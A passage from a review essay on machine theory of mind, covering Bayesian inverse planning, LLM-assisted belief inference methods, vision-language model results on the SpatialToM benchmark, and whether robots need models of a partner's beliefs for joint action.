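Before she walks, the observer expects her to go to the right-hand box with probability 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34. After she walks right, it is fairly confident that she saw the move. If she had walked left, the probability that she saw it would have dropped to below 0.05. BeliefNest's certainty gives the alternative a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise, so an observer that starts out certain can't learn from her behaviour.

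The same probabilities measure surprise, commonly defined as $-\log_2 P(a)$, in bits. When Sally walks right, the careful observer's surprise is 1.6 bits, compared with 3.3 for one that was sure she had missed the move and 0.15 for one that was sure she had seen it. Psychologists use surprise to study people who can't yet answer questions, such as infants. *SpatialToM* (Yin, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes POPKI, an inverse-planning model, as modelling how obstacles in a three-dimensional scene and an agent's earlier views shape knowledge and surprise. POPKI's surprise varies with what the agent could see in much the same way as human viewers' surprise does.

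### Food trucks

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) provides the most thorough comparison with human judgement. Participants watched animations of a hungry student on a campus with two parking spots, where a Korean, Lebanese or Mexican food truck might be. In one animation, the student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one.

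Participants concluded that he liked Mexican food best, although no Mexican truck had come that day, and that he had probably expected to find one in the far spot. Inverse planning explains why. If he preferred Korean food, the walk around the building would have been wasted effort. If he preferred Lebanese, he would have stayed when he saw that truck. A preference for Mexican food explains the whole route if he thought the truck might be in the far spot.

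For a single step, the model of Baker and colleagues looks like this, where $o$ is what the student sees from his position, and $b_0$ and $b_1$ are his beliefs before and after seeing it:

$$P(b_0,b_1,g,o,s\mid a)\ \propto\ \underbrace{P(a\mid b_1,g)}_{\text{acting}}\ \underbrace{P(b_1\mid o,b_0)}_{\text{updating}}\ \underbrace{P(o\mid s)}_{\text{seeing}}\ P(b_0,g,s)$$

The three labelled factors are the steps that lead from a person's position to their action. A belief record follows these steps only forward, from what the person could see to what they believe, while this model also uses what the person does next.

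In the first experiment, 16 people rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find in the far spot, in 73 different scenes. In the second, participants couldn't see where three food carts stood and had to work out from the student's path which cart was where. They knew his order of preference and that some carts might be closed. The researchers compared their model with three rivals. In "TrueBelief", the student always knows where everything is. In "NoCost", walking takes no effort. "MotionHeuristic" leaves out mental states and predicts the ratings from how the student moves towards or away from each spot, using weights fitted to the participants' answers. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with the average human judgement.

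| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

MotionHeuristic did as well as the full model on beliefs. Someone who walks towards a hidden spot usually expects to find something there, so movement alone indicates much of what they believe. But the heuristic was the worst of the four models on desires, and it needed 48 fitted weights to reach 0.61 in the second experiment. The full model has the advantage of accounting for all three kinds of judgement with one set of assumptions.

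These correlations show that the model attributes beliefs as people do. They don't show that the attributions are correct, because the student was an animated triangle with no beliefs. The researchers also left out five scenes that no rational student would have produced, although a real student might turn around for an unrelated reason, such as a phone call.

The second experiment is more useful for robots. Kolb and Feigh's kitchen robot couldn't represent a player who knew something the robot had missed. An observer that reasons backwards from actions can learn about the world from its partner. For example, if someone looks into a cabinet and leaves empty-handed, what they wanted probably isn't in there. Yin and colleagues test this kind of inference, which they call "action-based inference".

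### Language models in place of planners

The food-truck model has to plan the student's route for every combination of belief and goal to calculate how likely an action is. That is feasible on a small grid but not in a furnished flat. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to estimate these probabilities instead. Its method, BIP-ALM, turns a video and a written description into a list of facts and actions. Given a goal and a belief, the language model estimates how likely each observed action was. For each of two competing explanations, BIP-ALM multiplies these estimates together and takes into account how well the belief fits what the person could have seen. It then picks the more probable explanation.

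Jin and colleagues' test has 600 two-choice questions about 134 videos from VirtualHome, in which someone searches a flat for an object. Half of the questions are about what the person believes and half about what they want. In one type, the person opens a container, closes it again and takes nothing. The right answer is that they want something they haven't seen yet. GPT-4V chose it 4% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Jin and colleagues suspect that the errors came from treating something in the container as the person's goal.

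The belief questions are easier than they look, because a program could get all 300 right with the rule that people look where they think things are, without keeping track of what anyone has seen. In 200 of the questions, the person is about to open a container, and the right answer is that they think the object is in it, whether it is or not. In the other 100, they have passed a container and not gone back, and the right answer is that they think the object isn't there. The rule isn't a very accurate guide to what people believe, since someone who opens the first of eight identical cabinets may well think that the object is probably in one of the other seven.

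*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to pairs of people who may be helping or hindering each other. It contains 900 questions with three options each. In one scene, Jessica tells Kevin that the magazine is in the bedroom cabinet, and he finds nothing there. The paper's method, LIMP, uses a language model to estimate how likely each person's words and actions would be under each explanation. This works because language models are better at producing behaviour than at explaining it. GPT-4o answered only 53% of the questions correctly when the researchers gave it an accurate list of everyone's actions. LIMP answered 77% correctly when it used GPT-4o to estimate the probabilities.

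BIP-ALM and LIMP both rely on a researcher to decide which mental states matter. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates this step. It starts with the last thing the person did and as few variables as possible. If the answer is still uncertain, it adds a variable, such as the person's goal, and then goes back to earlier actions. In one example, a monkey damages a florist's roses, and the question is whether the florist believes they are still fresh. Using only the state of the roses and what she may have observed, AutoToM puts the probability at 0.5. It then adds her goal and her action. She starts arranging the roses for a customer's anniversary, which she would be unlikely to do if she knew about the damage.

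AutoToM stops when its answer is certain enough for the number of variables it has used. It cannot check whether the answer is right, so a bad but confident estimate from the language model can end the search early.

PIP-ToM, introduced in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026), has since overtaken it. PIP-ToM combines inverse planning with something like a belief record. It stores what each character has seen, done and heard, and who said it, then uses this evidence to raise or lower the probabilities in an existing inverse-planning model. A cabinet that the character found empty counts against the belief that the object is inside, while a cabinet they never opened has no effect. In a separate test where objects moved without a character's knowledge, using the stored evidence raised accuracy about that character's beliefs from 22% to 99%. Accuracy about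 the objects' real positions was 100% with or without it.

The table gives percentages of correct answers. The BIP-ALM figures come from Jin and colleagues and from Shi and colleagues, who used a fine-tuned Llama 2. The other figures come from Liao and colleagues.

| Method | MMToM-QA, beliefs | MMToM-QA, goals | MMToM-QA, all | MuMA-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5 | 88.5 | 93.0 | 93.5 |
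| GPT-4o alone | 55.7 | 32.3 | 44.0 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 98.0 | 49.7 | 73.8 | 85.5 |
| BIP-ALM | 80.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 33.9 |
| LIMP with GPT-4o | 60.0 | 50.7 | 55.3 | 76.6 |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 96.7 | 69.3 | 83.0 | 81.4 |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-4o | 99.7 | 90.3 | 95.0 | 92.6 |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 99.7 | 91.3 | 95.5 | 94.6 |

AutoToM scored 75.5% on MMToM-QA in the first version of its paper, so a few points' difference between methods may not mean much. The gap between the benchmark's two halves is much larger, with GPT-5.4 alone getting nearly all of the belief questions right but doing no better than chance on the goal questions. At least for these goal questions, inverse planning is still needed even with a newer model. On MuMA-ToM, however, GPT-5.4 alone beats both LIMP and AutoToM running on the older GPT-4o.

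PIP-ToM and AutoToM worked from the same reconstructed list of events, so the difference between them comes from their reasoning. Because neither had to work from raw video, the comparison provides little evidence of how well either would do with a robot's own camera. PIP-ToM also processes the questions with rules adapted to each task, whereas a robot helping someone in a kitchen would not be given a question with three possible answers.

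Robot researchers are nevertheless starting to use the same idea. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a person and a robot build something together, and each sees the target from a different side. For every target the person might have in mind, a language model predicts what the person would do next. The model compares these predictions with what the person has done, and the robot updates its estimate of the target.

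### Predictors without explicit beliefs

A program can also learn to predict behaviour directly from examples, much as MotionHeuristic does on a small scale. The best-known example is ToMnet, a neural network that Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced in 2018. It trains on the behaviour of many agents, then predicts what a new agent will do from that agent's past behaviour, so nobody has to write down how the agents plan or what they value. Chen, Vondrick and Lipson (2021) similarly trained a program to take an image of a scene with a robot in it and produce an image of what the robot will do.

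*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) points out a drawback of a purely learned network, which is that nobody can find Sally's belief in it and change it. Predicting what she would do if she thought a café was closed requires a model in which that belief is a separate variable. A purely learned predictor may also rely on regularities that stop holding. If Sally missed the diamond being moved in every training example, the network could learn that she always goes back to where she left it. The Sally-Anne control is meant to expose shortcuts like this one.

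Doering and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both approaches. They simulated pedestrians who walk to one of 24 places, such as somewhere to eat. Each pedestrian has preferences and may falsely believe that some places are closed. They trained a network to estimate these preferences and beliefs from earlier trips, and then to predict the destination from the estimates and the path so far. They compared it with an inverse planner and with networks that predict the destination without first estimating preferences and beliefs. The table shows how often each method predicted the right destination when pedestrians had combinations of false beliefs that did not occur in training.

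| Predictor | After 25% of the path | After 50% | After 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, current path only | 12.5 | 25.8 | 40.4 |
| Network, path and earlier trips | 17.4 | 26.3 | 38.8 |
| The same, also trained to name preferences and beliefs | 16.3 | 28.5 | 40.3 |
| Network that predicts from preferences and beliefs | 19.4 | 34.4 | 47.9 |
| Inverse planner | 24.8 | 34.0 | 48.3 |

The network with explicit preferences and beliefs is clearly the best of the four, and it does about as well as the planner when 50% or 75% of the path is visible. But when the whole path is visible, the planner predicts the right destination 94% of the time, compared with only 52% for the network. The planner benefits from a built-in assumption that pedestrians take nearly the shortest route, which is true in this simulation.

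Most of the network's success seems to come from the preferences, however. Removing the part that estimates beliefs changed accuracy by no more than one percentage point. That part also detected false beliefs poorly, scoring 33% on F1, a measure that combines how many of the false beliefs it found with how many of its findings were correct. In this test, explicit beliefs were still useful for predicting what a pedestrian would do if they believed something different. When the researchers marked a pedestrian's destination as closed in the network's estimate, the predicted probability of going there fell, as it should.

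### Several explanations for the same action

Bennett's objection that beliefs and goals can't be inferred independently of each other applies here too. Doering and colleagues call the inference "ill-posed", because any stretch of behaviour fits many combinations of mental states. Bayes' rule shows how much this difficulty matters in a given case, but doesn't remove it.

In the earlier calculation, the observer assumed that Sally wanted the diamond. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that she has come for her coat, which hangs next to the right-hand box. Someone who wants the coat walks right with probability 0.9, whatever they believe about the diamond.

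| Sally wants | Did she see the move? | Prior | After she walks right | After she also opens the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the diamond | yes | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| the diamond | no | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| her coat | yes | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| her coat | no | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

The probability that she saw the move is 0.60 after she walks right, compared with 0.79 without the coat. The coat explains her route just as well, so the route is weaker evidence about her belief.

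Priors are part of the answer. If it is a hot day and nobody needs a coat, the observer can return to an estimate close to 0.79. But the observer has to get its priors from a source such as the person's habits or the layout of the room, and if those priors are wrong, it will confidently draw the wrong conclusion.

Watching for longer also helps. The last column assumes that a person at the right-hand box opens it with probability 0.9 if they want the diamond and 0.05 if they want the coat. Once Sally opens it, she is very unlikely to want the coat, and the probability that she saw the move rises back to 0.78. In Doering and colleagues' simulation, the inverse planner's accuracy doubled between the first and third quarters of the path, but it was still below 50%, and by then a helper may have little time left to do anything useful. Some ambiguities remain however long the observer watches.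 If Sally only ever comes for her coat, the observer will never learn where she thinks the diamond is.

The agent could ask her what she is looking for. If she says the diamond, that rules out the two coat rows. Overhearing a conversation can also narrow the possibilities. In an example from Shi and colleagues, Alice puts away a book that was on Bob's desk. She could be tidying up or hiding it. If Bob had just asked her where the book was, she is much more likely to be hiding it.

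The benchmarks mostly avoid the problem of inferring beliefs and intentions together. Shi and colleagues found that several combinations of belief and intention could fit the same scene equally well, so each question in MuMA-ToM specifies all but one of the mental states and tests whether a method can infer the remaining one. The question about Jessica and the magazine, for example, assumes that she knows what is in the cabinet. Otherwise, she might have been trying to help but been mistaken about what was inside. High scores on MuMA-ToM therefore show that a method can infer one mental state when given the others, but a robot usually has to estimate all of them together.

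How much ambiguity a robot has to resolve depends on what it is about to do. If a chair stands between Sally and the right-hand box, the robot can move the chair whether she wants the diamond or the coat. But the robot should find out whether she is looking for the diamond before telling her where it is.

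## How well vision-language models reconstruct a partner's beliefs

PIP-ToM and AutoToM reasoned from a tidy list of events. An embodied agent has only its own camera images, so Yin and colleagues built SpatialToM to test how much vision-language models can work out from those. The benchmark has 1,172 questions about flats in the VirtualHome simulator, and more than half of the questions come with video. In a typical video, one agent, the observer, explores a flat and watches a partner explore it too. The model receives the observer's images and a question about the partner. The simulator records what both agents saw and did, so a program can compute the answers. The researchers checked that the observer's images contain enough evidence for those answers.

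The 14 types of question form three tiers. The 502 perception questions ask what the partner can see and how it looks to them. In "viewpoint inference", for example, the model picks the partner's view from four pictures. The 530 cognition questions are about what the partner knows or believes:

- In "knowledge attribution", the partner looks around a bedroom, and the model has to name the objects they have seen but can no longer see.
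- In "action-based inference", the partner is collecting beer and, as the question states, takes every bottle they find. They open a refrigerator whose inside the observer can't see, and leave with nothing. They must therefore believe that it held no beer.
- In "spatial correspondence", the partner reports seeing one radio on a table, one by a refrigerator and one on another table. The model has to say which of these the observer has already come across.
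- In "reference resolution", the observer knows of a toy in the bedroom and another in the kitchen. The partner goes off, spends some time out of sight, comes back and asks for "the toy". If they had time to reach only one of the toys, they must mean that one. Otherwise the right answer is "unsure".

"Belief revision" comes closest to the Sally-Anne test. The partner sees two similar bottles on two desks, then stands still while the observer moves one of them. Suppose the observer moves the bottle that was on the left-hand desk, and the question is about that bottle.

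| What the partner sees | Where they believe the bottle is |
|---|---|
| The observer taking it, and where it ends up | in the new place |
| The observer taking it, but not where it ends up | somewhere else, place unknown |
| Only a bottle arriving in a new place | uncertain, because it could be either bottle |
| Nothing | still on the left-hand desk |

The last row relies on the same default assumption as BeliefNest, that beliefs persist. The two middle rows involve a kind of uncertainty that BeliefNest can't represent with a single world.

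In the 140 action questions, the model must use what it has inferred about the partner. In "information selection", one of six cabinets contains a towel. The observer checks three empty ones alone, then watches the partner check two. The model must identify which cabinets the partner believes the observer knows to be empty, which is a second-order belief. A cabinet counts only if the partner opened or closed it with the observer in view. In "multi-agent collaboration", the model predicts which bottle the partner will take and chooses a different one for the observer by a stated rule. However, these questions have fixed answers. In a separate planning example, GPT-6 Astra predicted the partner's choice correctly but didn't always account for it in its plan.

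### Four models and a small human comparison

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for nine of the 14 types, and the average over all 14. The models answered directly, without any added memory. Types whose answer is a set of items have no simple guessing rate.

| Question type | Guessing | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint inference | 25 | 36 | 42 | 53 | 65 |
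| Visibility tracking | 25 | 41 | 43 | 57 | 63 |
| Knowledge attribution | 12.5 | 26 | 36 | 61 | 42 |
| Action-based inference | – | 52 | 82 | 96 | 88 |
| Belief revision | 20 | 10 | 20 | 23 | 43 |
| Spatial correspondence | 12.5 | 14 | 31 | 50 | 63 |
| Reference resolution | 33 | 24 | 44 | 52 | 54 |
| Information selection | – | 28 | 28 | 41 | 38 |
| Multi-agent collaboration | 25 | 58 | 67 | 71 | 69 |
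| Average of all 14 types | – | 36.6 | 47.2 | 61.8 | 65.0 |

The comparison between models isn't quite even. Gemini received its video as grids of small frames, and Claude received more heavily compressed images. Gemini, Claude and Astra all ran at a medium reasoning setting.

For a human baseline, some of the researchers answered 70 of the questions and averaged 93.6%. The models scored between 43% and 71% on the same 70. People who helped design the test have an advantage, so a stranger would probably score lower than 93.6%, but the best model would still be far behind.

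Astra scored 96% on action-based inference and 23% on belief revision, though both tasks ask what the partner believes. In action-based inference, the partner has looked into the refrigerator, so their belief about its contents is true. A model can answer by working out what was in there, without keeping the partner's belief separate from the facts. Bloom and German raised the same problem with true-belief tests for children. The action-based question also states the partner's goal and how they search, which an observer would normally have to infer. In belief revision, the observer has moved a bottle and knows where both bottles are, but the partner may not know. The 96% is therefore weak evidence that Astra can represent a belief that differs from what the observer knows.

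### Notes, more frames and complete records

A model can fail at belief revision because it misses something in the video or because it draws the wrong conclusion from what it detected. Yin and colleagues ran three further studies that help distinguish these two causes.

In the first, the models took notes as they watched, either as running text or as a graph of objects and relations. The instructions were essentially a rule for updating a belief record. In one of Astra's graphs, the entry for a wardrobe records that the partner has seen it but can't see it now, and lists the frames that support this.

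| Model | All types: no notes | Text | Graph | Belief revision: no notes | Text | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6 | 37.8 | 38.1 | 10.0 | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.2 | 50.3 | 50.5 | 20.0 | 28.6 | 24.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.8 | 60.3 | 59.2 | 22.9 | 21.4 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0 | 71.7 | 69.1 | 42.9 | 71.4 | 64.3 |

Gemini improved a lot with the notes, but Astra did not improve. Notes can also preserve mistakes. All four models got worse at judging what an obstacle hides when they kept a graph, and the researchers found wrong entries about visibility that persisted across updates. Taking notes also gave the models extra calls in which to reason, so it isn't clear that the notes themselves produced the gains.

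The second study varied how many video frames Astra received, using 20 questions from each of the eight types that use video. Accuracy was 57% with the full video and 55% with one frame every two seconds. Only spatial correspondence seemed to benefit from more frames, rising from 35% to 50%, a difference of three questions. Knowledge attribution stayed at 60% throughout. Skipped frames were therefore not the main cause of Astra's errors.

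In the third study, Astra received a complete written record instead of the video. The record listed the position of every object, the position and direction of both agents' cameras, and everything the agents did. It didn't include what either agent had seen or believed, so Astra still had to work that out. This study used 20 questions of each of the 14 types.

| Question type | Images or video | Complete record |
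|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint inference | 55 | 90 |
| Visibility tracking | 55 | 90 |
| Knowledge attribution | 60 | 85 |
| Action-based inference | 95 | 100 |
| Belief revision | 25 | 45 |
| Spatial correspondence | 50 | 90 |
| Reference resolution | 50 | 50 |
| Information selection | 45 | 90 |
| Multi-agent collaboration | 65 | 100 |
| Average of all 14 types | 61.1 | 87.1 |

Astra made 109 errors on the 280 questions when given images or video and 36 when given the record, so about two-thirds of its errors went away once it no longer had to interpret what the camera showed. Twenty-one of the remaining 36 errors were in belief revision and reference resolution. Mistakes about sightlines can't explain many of these, because Astra scored between 85% and 100% on each of the six kinds of perception question when it had the record.

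In information selection, a perceptual error can easily look like an egocentric one. When Astra worked from video, it repeatedly included cabinets that the partner had checked while the observer watched unseen, as if the partner knew what the observer had learned by watching. These errors disappeared when Astra worked from the record, so it had probably failed to see in the video which way the partner was facing.

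The record gives Astra more information than perfect eyesight would, because it includes events the observer never saw. The 87% is therefore an estimate of how well Astra reasons when it is given the events, and even a robot with a better camera would probably score lower.

Models do better still when a narrator also states who noticed what. In one illustrated story from *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the narrator says that a mother didn't hear her son change his mind about which toy he wanted. Claude Opus 4.7 answered every question correctly in 98% of the belief stories that give all the necessary information in words, compared with 96% for GPT-5.4 and 84% for people.

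### When the partner can't be sure

In 14 of the 20 belief revision questions in the third study, the partner can't tell which bottle has moved, so the right answer is "uncertain". Astra gave that answer to only five of them, even with the complete record. It named a definite place in the other nine, which made up most of its eleven errors on this task.

An egocentric error would produce a definite answer, because the observer carried the bottle and knows which one it was. The matching rule in Kolb and colleagues' robot would also produce a definite answer, because it assigns a new sighting to the nearest stored object of the same class, but this involves no confusion between the observer's knowledge and the partner's. We can't tell from the accuracy figures which of these is closer to what Astra does.

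On reference resolution, Astra had the opposite problem. It answered "unsure" to all 20 questions, both with video and with the record, although ten of them had a definite answer. Some caution is reasonable, because the answer key assumes that the partner walks at the same pace as the observer and takes a standard time to open a cabinet. But Astra gave the same answer regardless of the evidence, and its 50% score only reflects the share of questions for which "unsure" was right.

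Answering "uncertain" more often, whatever the question, can change a model's score a great deal. If Astra had answered "uncertain" to every belief revision question, it would have scored 70% instead of 45%. If the full set of 70 questions has a similar mix of correct answers, Gemini's jump from 43% to 71% with written notes may largely be due to answering "uncertain" more often. Checking this would require counting both the questions where Gemini wrongly answered "uncertain" and those where it wrongly gave a definite answer.

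Models also settle on beliefs too quickly in text-only tasks. In *MuSeToM*, Chan, Chung and colleagues (2026) gave 18 language models stories in which someone believes something and then notices a clue. For example, Noor thinks her cappuccino contains oat milk. She should change her mind if the foam tastes of almonds, but not if she only sees a carton of almond milk nearby, which may have nothing to do with her drink.

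When a clue was relevant but too weak to change the person's belief, 49.4% of the models' answers said the person had adopted the new belief, and 25.9% said the person was uncertain. At most a quarter gave the correct answer, that the person kept the old belief. I would not count all of the "uncertain" answers as failures, since the carton might well make Noor wonder.

 The 49.4% are harder to excuse.

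Chan and colleagues also compared pairs of clues from the same story, matched for the belief at stake and the sense involved. Models judged both clues correctly in 47.4% of pairs when a sufficient clue was paired with an irrelevant one, but in only 26.7% when it was paired with a suggestive one. Three graduate students who took the same test got about 94% right overall. The models tested were older than Astra, so the result supports the pattern but doesn't show how strong it is in the newest models.

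### Answers that follow the event

In *CARD*, Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026) examined the internals of four small open-weight vision-language models. In their grid world, two agents hold levers that open gates, and a third has to pass through both gates. Each agent sees only the squares around it. The researchers asked whether an agent had seen a partner release a lever or go through a gate.

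When the event was in the agent's view, the models were right 79% to 100% of the time. When it was out of view, they were right only 2% to 31% of the time, because they mostly answered that the agent had seen it anyway.

The models did have the missing information, at least in some form. Majumdar and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the models' internal activations. It classified statements about what the agent saw as true or false with 78% to 94% accuracy. The models' answers also depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked whether an agent who had missed the event *knew* that it had happened, the same models tended to answer correctly that the agent didn't. A benchmark that used only one wording would misrepresent what the models can do.

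### Where the partner thinks the observer is

In *Beyond the Cartesian Illusion*, Zhou and Kong (2026) gave vision-language models video from a camera worn by person A and asked where person B believes A is. The models usually had to choose between front-left, front-right, back-left and back-right. Zhou and Kong call this a second-order belief, but B's belief is itself first-order, because it is about A's position.

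When the researchers asked a Gemini model directly about B's belief, it was right 34.4% of the time. They then split the task in two. Gemini 2.5 Pro first noted whether B was visible, how far away B was and which side of B's head faced the camera. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then inferred B's belief from these notes. For instance, the researchers told it to answer that A was at B's front-left if A could see B's left cheek. If B was out of sight, they told it to use sounds, B's last known direction and A's own movements.

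This raised accuracy to 50.7%. The gain was largest when neither person could see the other, where accuracy rose from 21.2% to 47.7%. Zhou and Kong's figures don't support their claim that sound accounts for much of this gain. The best version used no sound, and adding sound improved accuracy by less than one percentage point when neither could see the other. The second model also received A's position and heading, which the direct version apparently did not, so this extra information may explain part of the improvement.

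Visual perception was again a serious limitation. Gemini identified B's orientation correctly only 59.7% of the time, and when B was in view, the second model passed that answer on unchanged. Prunty and colleagues' models had similar trouble identifying which way a figure faced, even with an arrow drawn on it. The first stage also took almost a minute per question, which is far too slow for a robot in a corridor.

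The correct answers come from an existing dataset of positions, not from asking B what they believed. In the published examples, the correct answer is A's actual direction from B, so the test treats B's belief as true even when B can't see A. A robot approaching a blind corner would need to recognize that the person on the other side may not know it is there, but none of the four answers allows for that.

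## Whether joint action requires a model of the partner's beliefs

Current models make many mistakes about what a partner believes. How much this matters depends on how often an agent needs to know those beliefs to work with someone. People wash dishes and move furniture together without seeming to think about each other's beliefs.

Sebanz, Bekkering and Knoblich (2006), in *Joint action*, define joint action as two or more people coordinating in space and time to change something in their surroundings. The definition doesn't mention beliefs. It also doesn't require a shared intention, so it is broader than the "intentional shared agency" that philosophers tend to study (Butterfill, 2017).

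According to Sebanz and colleagues, partners first need to attend to the same things, which gives them a perceptual form of common ground (the knowledge both believe they share). In one experiment, one person told another how to build a Lego model. Pairs took longer and made more errors when the instructor couldn't see the builder's workspace.

Partners also have to predict each other's actions and time their own to fit. Knoblich and Jordan had pairs keep a circle on a moving dot, with one person speeding the circle up and the other slowing it down. The dot turned abruptly at the edges of the screen, so the pair had to brake early. Pairs learned to do this as well as a single person only when a tone marked each button press, so that each knew when the other had acted.

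### An argument with a missing premise

The argument for giving a cooperative agent a model of its partner's beliefs goes like this:

1. Partners often see different things, so they come to believe different things.
2. What a partner does depends on what they believe.
3. To coordinate with a partner, an agent has to predict what they will do.
4. Therefore, the agent has to represent what the partner believes.

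The conclusion doesn't follow, because even if beliefs help cause everything a partner does, the agent may be able to predict the action from something easier to observe. A pedestrian who sees that the light is red for cars expects them to stop without considering what each driver believes about the light. The argument also needs the premise that nothing easier to observe predicts the partner's action well enough, which is true only for some tasks.

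### Carrying a table and fetching a screwdriver

When two people carry a table through a flat and one walks backwards, they see different things. But each feels the other push and pull through the table, and can immediately tell where the other is going and how fast. Vesper, Abramova and colleagues (2017), in *Joint Action*, call this haptic coupling. They report that pairs who balanced a pole together increased the forces between them, which gave both partners more information about each other's movements.

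Knowing a partner's task can also replace watching the partner. In another experiment that Vesper and colleagues describe, two people tried to land at the same moment after jumping different distances. They couldn't see or hear each other, but knowing how far the other had to jump was enough to adjust their timing.

Now suppose a dog lies down behind the person walking backwards. The other person can see the dog and should expect their partner, who can't see it, to keep going. This requires a judgement about what the partner can see now, but not a record of what they saw earlier. Someone who always calls out obstacles behind a partner walking backwards would do just as well.

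Later, the two put the table down to fix a leg. The partner left a screwdriver in the drawer before lunch, and someone has since moved it to the windowsill. The partner will look for it in one place or the other depending on whether they saw the move, as in the Sally-Anne test. The present scene doesn't show whether they did, because the partner stands in the same place and wants the same thing either way. An observer can predict where they will go only if it has kept some information about what they saw. The missing premise is therefore true here, at least until the partner sets off and their direction shows what they believe.

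However, the observer may not need the prediction. If it is standing next to the windowsill, it can hand over the screwdriver, which helps no matter what the partner believes.

### Choosing at the same time

Two people who meet in a corridor and keep stepping to the same side can both see the whole corridor, but neither knows what the other is about to do. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this problem in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, using agents running on Llama 3.3. In each of 15 rounds, two agents chose A or B at the same time without communicating. They got five points each if they chose differently and nothing if they chose the same.

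An agent of depth 0 responds to its partner's last choice. An agent of depth 1 assumes that its partner has depth 0, and an agent of depth 2 assumes that its partner has depth 1. These depths concern what the partner will choose, and no one has a false belief about the world.

Suppose both agents have just chosen A. An agent of depth 0 switches to B to differ from its partner. An agent of depth 1 expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A. An agent of depth 2 expects its partner to stay, so it switches. Agents of depth 0 and depth 2 therefore both switch, but a pair succeeds only if one agent switches and the other stays.

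| Depths | After both choose A | Points (maximum 75) | Steps to pass each other (limit 30) | Steps to deliver soup (limit 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | both switch | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| 1 and 1 | both stay | 0 | 30 | 96 |
| 2 and 2 | both switch | 0 | 30 | 84 |
| 0 and 2 | both switch | 0 | 30 | 95–99 |
| 0 and 1 | one switches | 75 | 7–8 | 44 |
| 1 and 2 | one switches | 75 | 7–8 | 49–51 |

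The last two columns come from a narrow grid where one agent has to make way for the other, and from a symmetrical kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked. In these settings too, two agents that model each other at the same depth do badly.

Mu and colleagues conclude that agents should match their depth of reasoning to their partner's. They built an agent that estimates its partner's depth from earlier rounds, and it scored at least 70 points with every partner of fixed depth. But two copies of it scored zero together when each always used the estimate that had been most successful so far. A version that chose among its estimates at random, favouring the more successful ones, scored 68 with a copy of itself. The randomness helped because it stopped the two from making the same choice every time.

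A convention would also solve the problem, as when everyone in a corridor keeps to the right. In the kitchen, an agent trained by reinforcement learning, with no explicit model of its partner, averaged 49 steps across different partners, compared with 48 and 49 for the adaptive agents.

Matching depths also mattered less when Mu and colleagues added a third option and made the agents' choices more random. Mismatched pairs then scored between 35 and 66 points, while one matched pair scored only 46.5. Mu and colleagues made both changes at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

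### The case for doing without belief models

Jung objects to treating understanding as inference from outside, and this objection applies to this whole argument. Jung adds that an onlooker can't always tell what an action means, because its meaning depends partly on how others respond to it. When two people carry a table, a push to the left could be a suggestion to turn or the start of a stumble, and the partner's reaction may be the only thing that settles which it is.

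Jung therefore wants roboticists to develop policies for starting, sustaining and repairing interactions. The robot would respond promptly, detect whether the person was responding to it, and recover when something went wrong. It would also use its own actions as probes, so if it couldn't tell which way to turn with the table, it could push gently and see whether its partner went along. Jung expects robots that rely on theory of mind to plateau in the social situations they can handle, but doesn't dismiss the approach.

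Jung cites large language models as evidence that mental-state inference isn't necessary, because they produce sensible replies by predicting what comes next. But a model may make those predictions by representing beliefs. Majumdar and colleagues, for example, probed vision-language models and found that they contained information about what agents had seen, even though the models often answered questions about it incorrectly.

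The screwdriver case is harder for this approach because two different histories lead to the same scene, but only one calls for a warning. Any policy that warns the right partner before they set off must retain some information about what that partner saw, whether or not its designers call this a belief. The information needn't be kept in a separate list, and a trained network could store it in a form that nobody can read. If a delay is acceptable, the robot doesn't need this information, because it can let the partner find the drawer empty and then help. This is repair in Jung's sense, and it is often good enough.

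van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025), in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, call it a misconception that every social interaction requires advanced theory of mind. In their example, a colleague in a hot office asks you to open the window, and you get up without a second thought. Only when you notice that the colleague is sitting closer to it do you start to wonder what they were thinking. Programs can manage without such reasoning too. The chess program Maia, which learned from human games, predicts a player's next move about half of the time in positions with several sensible options.

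van der Meulen and colleagues recommend that AI systems rely on scripts and heuristics by default and reason about mental states only when needed. They don't consider such reasoning redundant. In cooperative counting tasks, partners who already had a strategy no longer needed to think about each other, but they had needed to do so to establish it. Their advice also needs a qualification for cases like the screwdriver. An agent can put off reasoning about its partner's beliefs until there is a problem, but by then it is too late to start recording what the partner saw.

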